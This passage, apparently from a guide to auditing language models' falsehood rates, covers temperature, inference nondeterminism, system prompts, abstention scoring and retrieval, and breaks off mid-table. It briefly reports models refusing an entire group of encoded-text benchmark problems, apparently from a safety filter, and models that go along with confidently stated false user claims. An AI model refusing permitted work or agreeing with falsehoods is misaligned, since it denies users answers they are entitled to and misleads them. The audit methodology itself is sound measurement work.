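The model in the earlier example is unsure whether two countries signed a treaty in 1953 (true) or 1951 (false). Suppose each year is a single token, and the probabilities at temperature 1 are 60% for the true year and 40% for the false one, a ratio of 1.5. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio is 1.5², or 2.25, and the false year's probability falls to 31%. At 0.1, the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the false year's probability falls below 2%. At a temperature of 2, the false year's probability rises to 45%.

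At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding. Many services also offer a setting called top-p, which restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Top-p excludes unlikely tokens, so it can also change the falsehood rate.

### Why answers differ at temperature 0

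The same prompt often produces different text from run to run even under greedy decoding, which involves no chance, because computers round. They store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A logit is the result of a very large number of additions, so its last digits can change with their order.

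*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, argues that the order of additions varies mainly because of the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. With few requests, the software may split a single sum among several of the graphics processor's cores to keep them busy, whereas with many, each core can do whole sums on its own. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. A common explanation is that the cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but this is not the main cause according to the paper, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives identical results down to the last bit.

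These rounding differences rarely matter when one token is much more probable than the others. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measured the effect on token probabilities across several processors, batch sizes and models, concludes that probabilities near 0 or 1 are the least sensitive. Short answers also vary less, because they contain fewer tokens that could change.

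Servers can also produce different answers when they handle only one request at a time. Many store intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tasks in which a model calls software tools over many steps, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. Repeated runs matched in every token when reuse was off. With reuse on, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, departed from the run without reuse in 37.4% of the tasks. This rose to 82.5% when the model's weights took up four bits each instead of 16, a common way to save memory. One changed token in such a task can alter a tool call and everything after it, so the figures for single answers would probably be lower.

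The stored results depend on what the server processed before it received the request. In one configuration, two runs of the same tasks with reuse switched on differed in 20.0% to 28.7% of the tasks, depending on which of five random orders the tasks came in. An auditor who sends the same prompt ten times in a row may therefore get one answer calculated from scratch and nine that reuse its stored results.

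### Deterministic serving

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. After the company replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

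Deterministic processing is slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement, about 60% longer than normal. SGLang, another open-source serving program, added a deterministic mode soon afterwards. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34%. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

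At its launch, SGLang's mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The large Qwen model from the Feynman test is one of these. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *Same Request, Different Answer* found no such mode in version 0.11.0 of vLLM. Auditors can use the mode only if they run the model themselves or can get the provider to switch it on.

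SGLang also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so the same prompt and seed produce the same answer even above temperature 0. An auditor can therefore make the audit reproducible at the temperature users get. If the auditor samples several answers to a prompt, each needs a different seed, because the same seed would produce identical answers.

### Differences in wording and differences in truth

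The 80 distinct versions among the 1,000 texts in the Feynman test do not necessarily differ in truth. All 1,000 texts began with the same 102 tokens. They first diverged at the next token, where 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City". Both can be true, since Queens is part of New York City. Thinking Machines Lab did not check the remaining 900 or so tokens of each text for truth. A biography of that length makes dozens of claims, and some versions could well contain an error that others lack.

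Atil and colleagues measured separately how consistent models' wording and answers were across runs. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times at temperature 0 on eight multiple-choice tasks. On European history questions with examples in the prompt, GPT-4o produced identical text in all ten runs for 9% of the questions and chose the same option in all ten for 81%.

On some tasks, the best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points. These gaps are less alarming than they sound because each task had only 100 to 282 questions. GPT-4o's chosen option varied between runs on 50 of the 100 college mathematics questions. If each of those 50 had an even chance of being right on every run, the best and worst of ten runs would typically differ by about 11 points. Atil and colleagues also report gaps of around 70 points between two hypothetical scores, one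 counting a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right and the other only if all ten did.

These models are now old, and the measurements on newer ones mostly concern programming and other tasks with a checkable result. They show the same pattern of unstable individual answers and fairly stable averages:

- *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the code in each experiment at temperature 0. All of them were correct, and they differed only in such things as variable names and comments.
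- *SWE-Proof* (2026) repeated runs on 500 software tasks four times with independent sampling. The standard deviation of the success rate between runs was at most 1.3 points, yet 4% to 14% of the tasks, depending on the setting, succeeded on some runs and failed on others.
- In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), three runs of GPT-5 all had success rates close to 96%. For 10 of the 43 requirements, the number of valid test cases changed between runs.

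*Same Request, Different Answer* found that in mathematics, too, reusing stored results turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps, may not give more consistent results at temperature 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs and reports that the variation between repeated evaluations never decreased at temperature 0 and sometimes increased. In its example, the variation for Qwen3-32B rose from 0.7% to 1.2%, but with ten evaluations at each temperature, chance could explain an increase of that size. The lack of any decrease is more convincing because it held across the configurations.

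None of these experiments graded open factual answers for truth. Their results on other tasks suggest that rounding will turn few true answers false, and about as many false answers true. If so, the overall falsehood rate at temperature 0 should be nearly the same on every run, although a given prompt may produce a falsehood on one run and not on the next.

### Temperature 0 as a different configuration

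Suppose a model is unsure about 10% of prompts. At temperature 1, it answers each of these falsely 40% of the time and never answers any other prompt falsely, so its falsehood rate is 4%. Under greedy decoding the rate is 0%, because the model always gives the more probable answer, which is the true one. If the 40% were 60%, the rate would be 6% at temperature 1 and 10% under greedy decoding, because the false answer would be the more probable one.

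The formula gives the rates in between:

| Temperature | False answer has 40% at temperature 1 | False answer has 60% at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 10% |

Lowering the temperature can therefore raise or lower the falsehood rate, depending on whether true answers are more likely than false ones on the prompts where the model is uncertain. An audit at temperature 0 could pass a model that gives users false answers 4% of the time, or fail one that is acceptable in use.

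The table assumes one-token answers with only two candidates. With more candidates, greedy decoding can hide falsehoods even on prompts where sampled answers are usually wrong. If the true name has a probability of 40% and three false names have 20% each, sampled answers are wrong 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always gives the true name.

In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a school mathematics question about missed karate classes. Qwen2-7B gave the correct answer, 4, under greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. The four wrong answers they print differ in the final number or in the reasoning. The greedy answer reached the right number by chance, by subtracting a price of 6 dollars from 10 classes, so a grader who checked the whole answer for truth would probably have marked it false.

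### Why a lower temperature doesn't make the audit more precise

At temperature 0, nearly all repeated answers to a prompt agree, so the variance within prompts is close to zero and ρ, the correlation between answers to the same prompt, is close to 1. It stays slightly below 1 only because rounding can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Ten answers per prompt therefore give little more information than one.

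In the second case in the table, the variance between prompts at temperature 1 is 0.0324 and the variance within them is 0.024, so ρ is 0.57. With 400 prompts and ten answers each, the standard error is 0.93 percentage points. Greedy decoding makes the answers more consistent by removing the variance within prompts, but it raises the variance between them to 0.09. The audit becomes less precise, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

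Miller makes the same argument with a true/false version of the earlier example, in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each chance above one half becomes 1 and each below becomes 0. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce it. In a second example, the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Temperature 0 then also raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4, and the variance between questions grows about fivefold. Miller therefore advises evaluators not to lower the temperature to gain precision, unless they want to study the lower temperature itself.

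The threefold increase applies to an evaluator who could otherwise repeat each question many times. With one answer per question, the total variance in Miller's first example is 1/4 at either temperature. More generally, the simple formula applies when there is one answer to each of many independent prompts, so temperature can affect the standard error only by changing the falsehood rate.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, uses temperature 0 for its main results because scores at the default temperature varied a good deal between runs. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, where a stable ranking is useful. But a certificate is meant to describe what users get, and a stable score doesn't help with that if it was measured at a temperature they don't use.

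### Falsehood rates measured at different temperatures

The evidence on how temperature affects falsehoods is mixed. *HalluHard* found a negligible effect. The largest other study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), tested models on questions about supplied documents. It compared four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1) for 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations, but fabrication was more often lowest at a higher temperature. The study warns that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

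That warning is too strong, because three of the four temperatures are above 0. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would still come out best in about three-quarters of the comparisons. The size of the effect is more informative, and it was modest. With the longest documents, the difference in accuracy between temperatures was mostly below two percentage points. Even a difference that small could determine whether a model with an estimated falsehood rate of 3% meets a limit of 4%.

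Two smaller studies found opposite trends. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit job advertisements and counted fabrications, such as software that the original did not mention. The average per résumé was 2.48 at temperature 0, 2.12 at 0.3, 1.72 at 0.7 and 1.80 at 1. The 95% interval at temperature 0 is about 1.0 to 4.0, so these differences may be due to chance. With all their safeguards on, the average instead rose with temperature, from 0.12 to 0.24, but the total only rose from three fabrications to six. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B described molecules less accurately as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

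Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) show why results can differ so much between models in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*. They asked open models the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times.

| Model | Accuracy at 0.3 | Accuracy at 1 | Consistent answers at 0.3 | Consistent answers at 1 |
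|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59.0% | 42.8% | 53% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 64.5% | 61.6% | 79% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 98% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 82.6% | 82.3% | 96% | 87% |

The small base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, lost 16 points of accuracy at the higher temperature. Its instruction-trained version lost only three, but its answers became much less consistent. The accuracy of the two large models hardly changed, and their errors were also consistent. Even at temperature 1, Llama-3.3-70B gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 16% of the questions, as it might if it had learned a falsehood in training.

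Multiple-choice questions only require a model to choose a letter, which limits how far its answer can go wrong. Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 and found little difference for GPT-4-Turbo on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Redux (82.6% and 82.4%). On HumanEval, where models write programs, sampling lowered its accuracy from 89.6% to 84.1% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 58.5% to 31.8%. One badly chosen token can make a whole program fail, and the same may be true of a long factual answer. But on MMLU-Redux, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored three points higher with sampling.

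Burkert and colleagues tested five recent models for equivalence, which is a stricter standard than failing to find a difference. They asked whether each model's score at its default temperature differed from its score at temperature 0 by no more than 5% of the scale. Four of the five passed on grammar, and four passed on translation. The exception on grammar was DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose accuracy was 3.4 points lower at its default temperature. A tolerance of five points is reasonable for ranking models with widely different scores, but it is too wide for a certificate with a limit of 4%, because a model could go from no falsehoods to 5% and still count as equivalent.

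An auditor therefore can't infer the falsehood rate at one temperature from the rate at another, and has to measure each directly. This applies even to large instruction-trained models, although they seem to be less sensitive to temperature than small ones, at least on multiple-choice questions.

### Reasoning effort and fixed temperatures

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often offer a setting for its length. Longer reasoning might help a model catch a mistake, but it also means more tokens on which two runs can diverge. Atil and colleagues found that runs agreed less when outputs were longer, though the models they tested did not reason in this way.

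*ReasonBENCH* (2025) varied the effort setting of three reasoning models, with ten independent runs at each level. Higher settings reliably used more tokens and cost more, but the differences in quality were not statistically reliable and the variation between runs did not shrink. This null result comes from three models on reasoning tasks, so it doesn't show that effort has no effect on falsehoods. In *M-GATE*, switching on reasoning reliably improved translation, but had a smaller effect on detecting grammatical errors and made some models worse. Burkert and colleagues treat each reasoning setting as a separate configuration, and auditors should do the same.

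Some reasoning models don't let the caller choose the temperature. GPT-5 had no such setting when *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* tested it. In tests run between March and July 2026, Burkert and colleagues also found models that don't accept temperature 0 when reasoning is on. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) distinguishes providers that reject the temperature parameter from those that accept but ignore it and those that apply it.

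A service that ignores the temperature setting can lead an auditor to report a temperature that the model never used. Because rules differ between models and change over time, the auditor should read the provider's current documentation for the exact model and then test the setting. One way is to ask for something with many equally good answers, such as a girl's name, 30 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at the default. If the answers are just as varied at temperature 0, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

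A fixed temperature is not much of a problem for a certificate, because the auditor gets the same setting as everyone else. Models with a fixed temperature are also not necessarily less stable. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* repeated a test five times on nine models without temperature control and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. Claude's answers matched across runs no more often than the other models' did, and its five results were the most widely spread of the ten. Only one model ran at temperature 0, so this is weak evidence about the setting in general, but it is another reason not to rely on temperature 0 for repeatable answers.

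### Running the audit

The auditor should use the settings of the deployed product, including its temperature, top-p and reasoning effort. If the product leaves a setting at the provider's default, the audit should too. The auditor should use temperature 0 only if the product does. In that case, repeated answers to the same prompt add almost no information, so the auditor should ask each prompt once and use the rest of the budget for new prompts.

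Repeated answers should cover several days and both busy and quiet hours, because batch size depends on load. The earlier experiments suggest that load changes individual answers more than it changes the average, so this is mainly a precaution against larger faults, such as a broken search tool or an unannounced change of model. It takes little extra effort. If the falsehood rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one percentage point, running the invented audit on a single day would raise its standard error from 0.68 to 1.21 points, while spreading it over ten days would raise it to only 0.75. The auditor should also mix the prompts on each day instead of sending all repeats of one prompt together, so that stored results from one run don't affect the next more than they would in normal use.

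If every prompt runs once a day, the auditor can test whether the days differ. Because the prompts are the same each day, differences in difficulty between them cancel out. The test is simple to do by computer:

1. Calculate the falsehood rate for each day and the variance of these daily rates.
2. For each prompt separately, shuffle its answers at random among the days, and calculate the variance again.
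3. Repeat the shuffling several thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions have a variance as large as the real one, the days probably differ.

In the invented audit, each of ten days would have 400 answers and about 12 falsehoods. Six of these come from the prompts that always fail, so only the 20 mixed prompts can make the daily number vary. A day with 18 or more falsehoods would occur by chance in only about 5% of audits. An auditor who treated the 400 answers as independent would expect such a day in almost half of all audits and would probably ignore it. But the test will miss small shifts, because a rise in one day's rate from 3% to 3.5% would add only two falsehoods.

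*M-GATE* reports a result that would need such a check. For each language, the best and worst of a model's three runs at the default temperature differed by a median of 0.22 in accuracy on 100 sentences. Even if every verdict were a coin toss, the typical difference would be less than 0.1. Something, such as a change at the endpoint, may have shifted whole runs. Alternatively, the 0.22 may refer to the benchmark's main score, which runs from −1 to 1. It would then correspond to only about 0.11 in accuracy, close to what chance would produce.

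If one day's results stand out, the auditor should read that day's answers before deciding what to do. The auditor can repeat the run if their own software failed, but should keep the results in the estimate if the service was worse that day, because users had to rely on it then too.

An auditor who keeps every raw answer, and not just the grader's verdict, can check whether two runs differed in truth or only in wording, and can regrade all the answers if the answer key turns out to be wrong. The auditor also needs to record the time of each request and the settings sent with it. If an answer from a hosted model is lost, sending the same request again may not recreate it, even at temperature 0.

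## How system prompts and prompt format change the falsehood rate

A hospital and a travel agency can run the same model at the same temperature and still get different falsehood rates, because each puts its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. These instructions can affect any answer, even if they don't mention truth.

### What standing instructions do

Instructions about uncertainty have the most direct effect. Telling the model "Say that you don't know if you are unsure" lets it abstain, which prevents some falsehoods but also some true answers. Telling it "Always give the customer an answer" pushes it to guess.

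An instruction to be brief could raise or lower the falsehood rate. A short answer contains fewer claims that could be false, but correcting a mistaken assumption in a question takes more words than going along with it. An instruction to agree with the user is harmless when the user is right, but it may lead the model to confirm a mistaken belief, such as that a useless remedy works.

Many system prompts also give the model a persona. A model playing an astrologer will probably say things that graders mark as false. Some prompts state today's date, which the model cannot know from its training data. The date lets the model calculate somebody's age correctly, and the model may also warn that its information about current ministers is old. Without the date, it may treat the end of its training data as the present. None of the experiments below isolates the effect of a persona or a date on falsehoods,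 so an auditor has to measure these effects directly.

### Abstentions and the two denominators

Suppose the developer in the invented audit adds an instruction to decline when unsure, and the auditor runs the 400 prompts ten times each again. The number of falsehoods falls from 120 to 60. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many questions the model still answers:

| Model's behaviour | Answered | False | False, share of all responses | False, share of attempted answers | True answers |
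|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, answers everything | 4,000 | 120 | 3% | 3% | 3,880 |
| Declines half the time at random | 2,000 | 60 | 1.5% | 3% | 1,940 |
| Declines mostly where it would be wrong more often | 3,600 | 60 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 3,540 |

Measured over all responses, the falsehood rate halves in both cases. But a model that declines at random is no more reliable when it answers, and its users lose half of the true answers. The share of attempted answers that are false is more useful to someone who has received an answer, though a model can lower it by attempting only easy questions. The auditor should therefore publish the numbers of responses, attempted answers and false answers, so that readers can calculate both rates.

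Abstentions also make the audit less precise. If the model always declines the same 200 prompts and answers the other 200 ten times each, a rate of 3% among its answers has an upper bound of 4.6%, compared with 4.1% if it answered all 400 (with ρ still 0.6). If it declines a prompt only on some runs, the number of answers varies between prompts. The cluster bootstrap can account for this if the auditor recounts both the falsehoods and the attempted answers in every bootstrap sample.

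The choice of denominator can also change how two models compare. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four models, at their default settings, the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. The models' scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 28% of all the questions falsely and Claude Opus 4.5 about 30%. But Gemini attempted nearly every question and Claude only about two thirds, so the falsehood rates among attempted questions were about 28% for Gemini and 45% for Claude.

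Abstentions need to be counted carefully, because a reply like "I'm not certain, but probably 1951" could be counted as either an answer or an abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared automatic graders with checked labels for 240 replies. A language model grader agreed with the labels on 97% of replies, while a program that searched for set phrases and matching names agreed on 84%.

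Models also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. In *Relay-Bench* (2026), a small test of long reasoning chains, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest hallucination rate of three leading models but also gave the fewest usable answers. It refused every problem in one group containing encoded text, apparently because of a safety filter. An auditor should count such refusals separately, since they don't show that the model recognises what it doesn't know.

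### Telling a model to decline when unsure

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured what happens when a prompt asks a model to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain. They used PopQA, whose questions often concern obscure people and works. Every question has a correct answer. The second and fourth columns of figures below follow from their published rates:

| Model and instruction | Answered | False, share of all questions | False, share of attempted answers | True, share of all questions |
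|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, none | 97% | 52% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5 mini, decline if uncertain | 29% | 6% | 22% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, none | 99.9% | 44% | 44% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, decline if uncertain | 70% | 23% | 33% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, none | 96% | 66% | 68% | 31% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, decline if uncertain | 0.2% | 0.02% | 12% | 0.2% |

One instruction cut GPT-5 mini's false answers to an eighth of their former number, but it also halved the number of true answers, so the falsehood rate among attempted answers fell only to about two fifths of its former level. Llama almost stopped answering, and its 12% falsehood rate is based on so few answers that the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 23%.

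Zong and colleagues tested whether the models declined the right questions by asking for a best guess after each "I don't know". GPT-5 mini had withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its correct ones. Gemini had withheld 47% of its wrong answers and 16% of its correct ones, and Llama had withheld nearly 100% of both. An auditor can easily add the same follow-up question.

*Dr. No* (2026) found a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. Instructing the models to abstain greatly improved how they handled unanswerable questions on one test, but their accuracy on answerable questions collapsed.

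Prompt wording also affects the falsehood rate. With a longer prompt that included a request for a confidence score, the points for each outcome and principles of truthfulness, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were false. Across three sets of instructions, the falsehood rates among the model's answers were 22%, 36% and 53%.

### Stating a confidence threshold

"If uncertain" does not specify how uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper by Kalai and the same co-authors, proposes that evaluators put a confidence threshold t in the prompt, together with the scoring rule that makes it worth following. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

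p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75% (the paper misprints it as 2) and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

Kalai and colleagues tried this in their 2026 experiment, using an equivalent rule that rewards abstaining. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. At 50%, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones improved for every model, and Grok 4 improved most, from 2 to 22 points. At 75% and 90%, however, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains, so by the formula more than a quarter of their attempted answers were false at 75% and more than a tenth at 90%. A deployer who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" cannot assume that 90% of the answers will be true.

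Smaller models may ignore a stated threshold and react instead to the mention of abstaining. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

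Zong and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-5 mini. When they multiplied the announced penalty for a wrong answer by 100, about 42% of its answers were false, the same as before. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 lowered this to about 29%, though with a wide margin of error. Developers may be able to train models to follow such thresholds, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) claims to have done. Until an auditor has checked that a model follows the stated threshold, a high abstention rate is no evidence that it does.

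### Instructions to be brief and pressure to agree

The main evidence on brevity comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. *Phare* gave 17 models 876 prompts in English, French and Spanish, generated from satirical articles and posts. One prompt asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A model failed if it presented the satire as fact, according to a majority vote of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three were also among the 17 models tested.

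About half of the prompts had a neutral instruction or none, and the rest had an instruction to answer briefly. Each group used four wordings so that no single phrase could account for the result. Instructions to answer briefly significantly affected 11 of the 17 models, lowering their performance by up to 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among those affected, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant change.

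These questions are unusually sensitive to brevity because many contain a false assumption that takes space to correct. The effect on a hospital's ordinary questions could be much smaller. The models are also old, although Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* reports that newer models do not consistently do better on hallucination. An auditor should test the effect of brevity rather than assume a 20% penalty.

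Le Jeune and colleagues found that 10 of the 17 models they tested were significantly less likely to reject a false or controversial claim when the user stated it confidently, with accuracy falling by up to 15%. They did not test a system prompt that tells the model to agree with the user, but it would presumably have at least as strong an effect on these models.

Pressure from a user can also make a model abstain. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41 percentage points in gpt-oss and 21 in Qwen3.5 when the evidence was neutral. The insistent message also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the request may have caused some or all of the increase. An auditor who counted only falsehoods could have mistaken this change for greater truthfulness.

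### Format and paraphrase

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews early studies that found models were sensitive even to prompt changes that preserve meaning. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as separators, capitalization and spacing, and measured how much the scores varied. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million test cases in all, and found that paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another 2024 study, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

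Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They attribute much of the reported sensitivity to two scoring methods. One compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, without looking at what it would write. The other accepts only exact wording, so a correct answer counts as wrong if a new prompt leads the model to use a synonym. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are less sensitive to the template than earlier work suggested. Audits that grade answers by meaning should avoid most of this problem.

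Models also differ in how sensitive they are to prompts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that almost all instruction-trained models were less sensitive than their base models, and that small models were more sensitive than large ones. Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than ordinary models from the same family. These results come mainly from multiple-choice science questions and open models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, argues that phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools still affect recent models, even though these models no longer need carefully chosen examples.

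So the swings of 40 points or more are probably a poor guide to today's leading models. But nobody has shown that the remaining effect on open factual answers is below one percentage point, which is the gap between the estimate and the limit in the invented audit. The auditor can reduce the risk by using questions as real users typed them, typos included, instead of rewriting them all in one tidy format. Several wordings of the same question still belong to one cluster.

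Rewording a question can also change what it takes for granted, and so which risk an audit measures. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about terms that do not exist. They hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what the term meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed.

### Choosing which system prompts to test

A popular model may run behind thousands of system prompts, many of them confidential, and deployers can change them at any time, so no auditor can test them all. The simplest approach is to test each model with the developer's default system prompt or with none. This allows a fair comparison between models, but the measured falsehood rate applies only to deployments that use the same setup. The experiments with abstention show how much the rate can differ in other deployments.

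If deployers share their system prompts, the auditor can draw a random sample and estimate the average rate across deployments. Individual deployments can still exceed the 4% limit when the average is below it. For example, if the true rates are normally distributed with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, about one deployment in six is above the limit.

The auditor can also write a set of system prompts that businesses might use and that are likely to raise the falsehood rate, such as instructions to be brief, to agree with customers or never to admit ignorance. A model that stays below the limit under all of these will probably do so under milder prompts, although the auditor may have missed a worse one. The set should exclude instructions to state particular falsehoods, because any model that follows instructions would fail.

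*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares 72 system prompts with a baseline that has none. The prompts cover eight kinds of instruction, each written at three levels of explicitness with three wordings per level. Auditors could adapt this design. Using several wordings lets them check whether a change comes from the instruction itself or from a particular wording.

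An auditor can reuse the same questions and verified answers to test more system prompts. Instead of asking each of the 400 questions ten times under one system prompt, the auditor could ask each once under ten different system prompts and still collect 4,000 answers. At a falsehood rate of 3%, the standard error for each system prompt would be 0.85 percentage points, compared with 0.68 for the single one in the original design. For a general-purpose model, the best choices are probably the default system prompt and a handful of unfavourable ones. A deployer who wants assurance about one product should have the auditor test that product's own system prompt.

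## How retrieval and tool access change the falsehood rate

Many deployed models can use retrieval, which means looking things up on the web or in a deployer's own documents before answering. Retrieval can supply facts that the model never learned or that have changed since its training, but it can also supply false information. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that ChatGPT has browsing on by default but that many API requests don't use it, so the configuration in ChatGPT often differs from the one used through the API.

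### From question to cited answer

Suppose somebody asks a ministry's assistant how much a housing benefit pays. It has paid 430 euros a month since April, but the model's training data contains the old amount, 400 euros. An answer with retrieval takes six steps, and a falsehood can enter at any of them:

1. The model, or software in front of it, decides whether to search. Without a search, the answer will be 400 euros. A model that is confident of an outdated fact may see no need to check it.
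2. The model writes a query. It may leave out a condition, such as the region, or copy an error from the question. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a mistaken name as an example of such an error.
3. A search engine looks for matches in its index, a stored record of pages that it collected earlier. The index may still contain the ministry's page from March, or lack the page altogether.
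4. The engine ranks the matches. A high rank doesn't mean that a page is true, and a popular advice site with the old amount may come out above the ministry.
5. The software passes the top results to the model. Space is limited, so it may pass on only short extracts and cut the table that contains the new amount.
6. The model writes the answer. It may misread a page, fill a gap from memory, or cite a page that doesn't support the sentence.

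If the model finds the advice site and accurately repeats its claim that the benefit pays 400 euros, the answer is still false, and a truthfulness audit should count it as a falsehood. If the model says 430 euros but cites a page about some other benefit, the answer is true and only the citation is wrong. The auditor should record bad citations separately, because they make an answer hard to check but don't make it false.

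Retrieval also doesn't address some causes of falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that search may not help with miscalculations, such as miscounting the letters in a word. It also argues that when a search finds nothing conclusive, a model still scores better by guessing if graders give no credit for abstaining.

Results with retrieval depend on the model as well as the pages retrieved. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gave five Qwen3 models web results and asked them to find and correct hallucinations in a text. Search improved all the measures on average and helped weaker models more than stronger ones, but weaker models with search could still do worse than the best models without it. This is only indirect evidence about falsehood rates, because checking a text is a different task from answering a question.

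### The same model with search on and off

The most direct comparison by a developer is in the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI used prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact asks for detailed answers about concepts or about objects such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. An older OpenAI model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The error rates are in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

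*HalluHard*, an academic paper, made the same comparison in three-turn conversations with harder questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Except on programming questions, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a claim failed if the source didn't exist or didn't support it.

| Model | Prompts | Measured by | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
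| GPT-5-thinking | LongFact, concepts | OpenAI | 1.1% | 0.7% |
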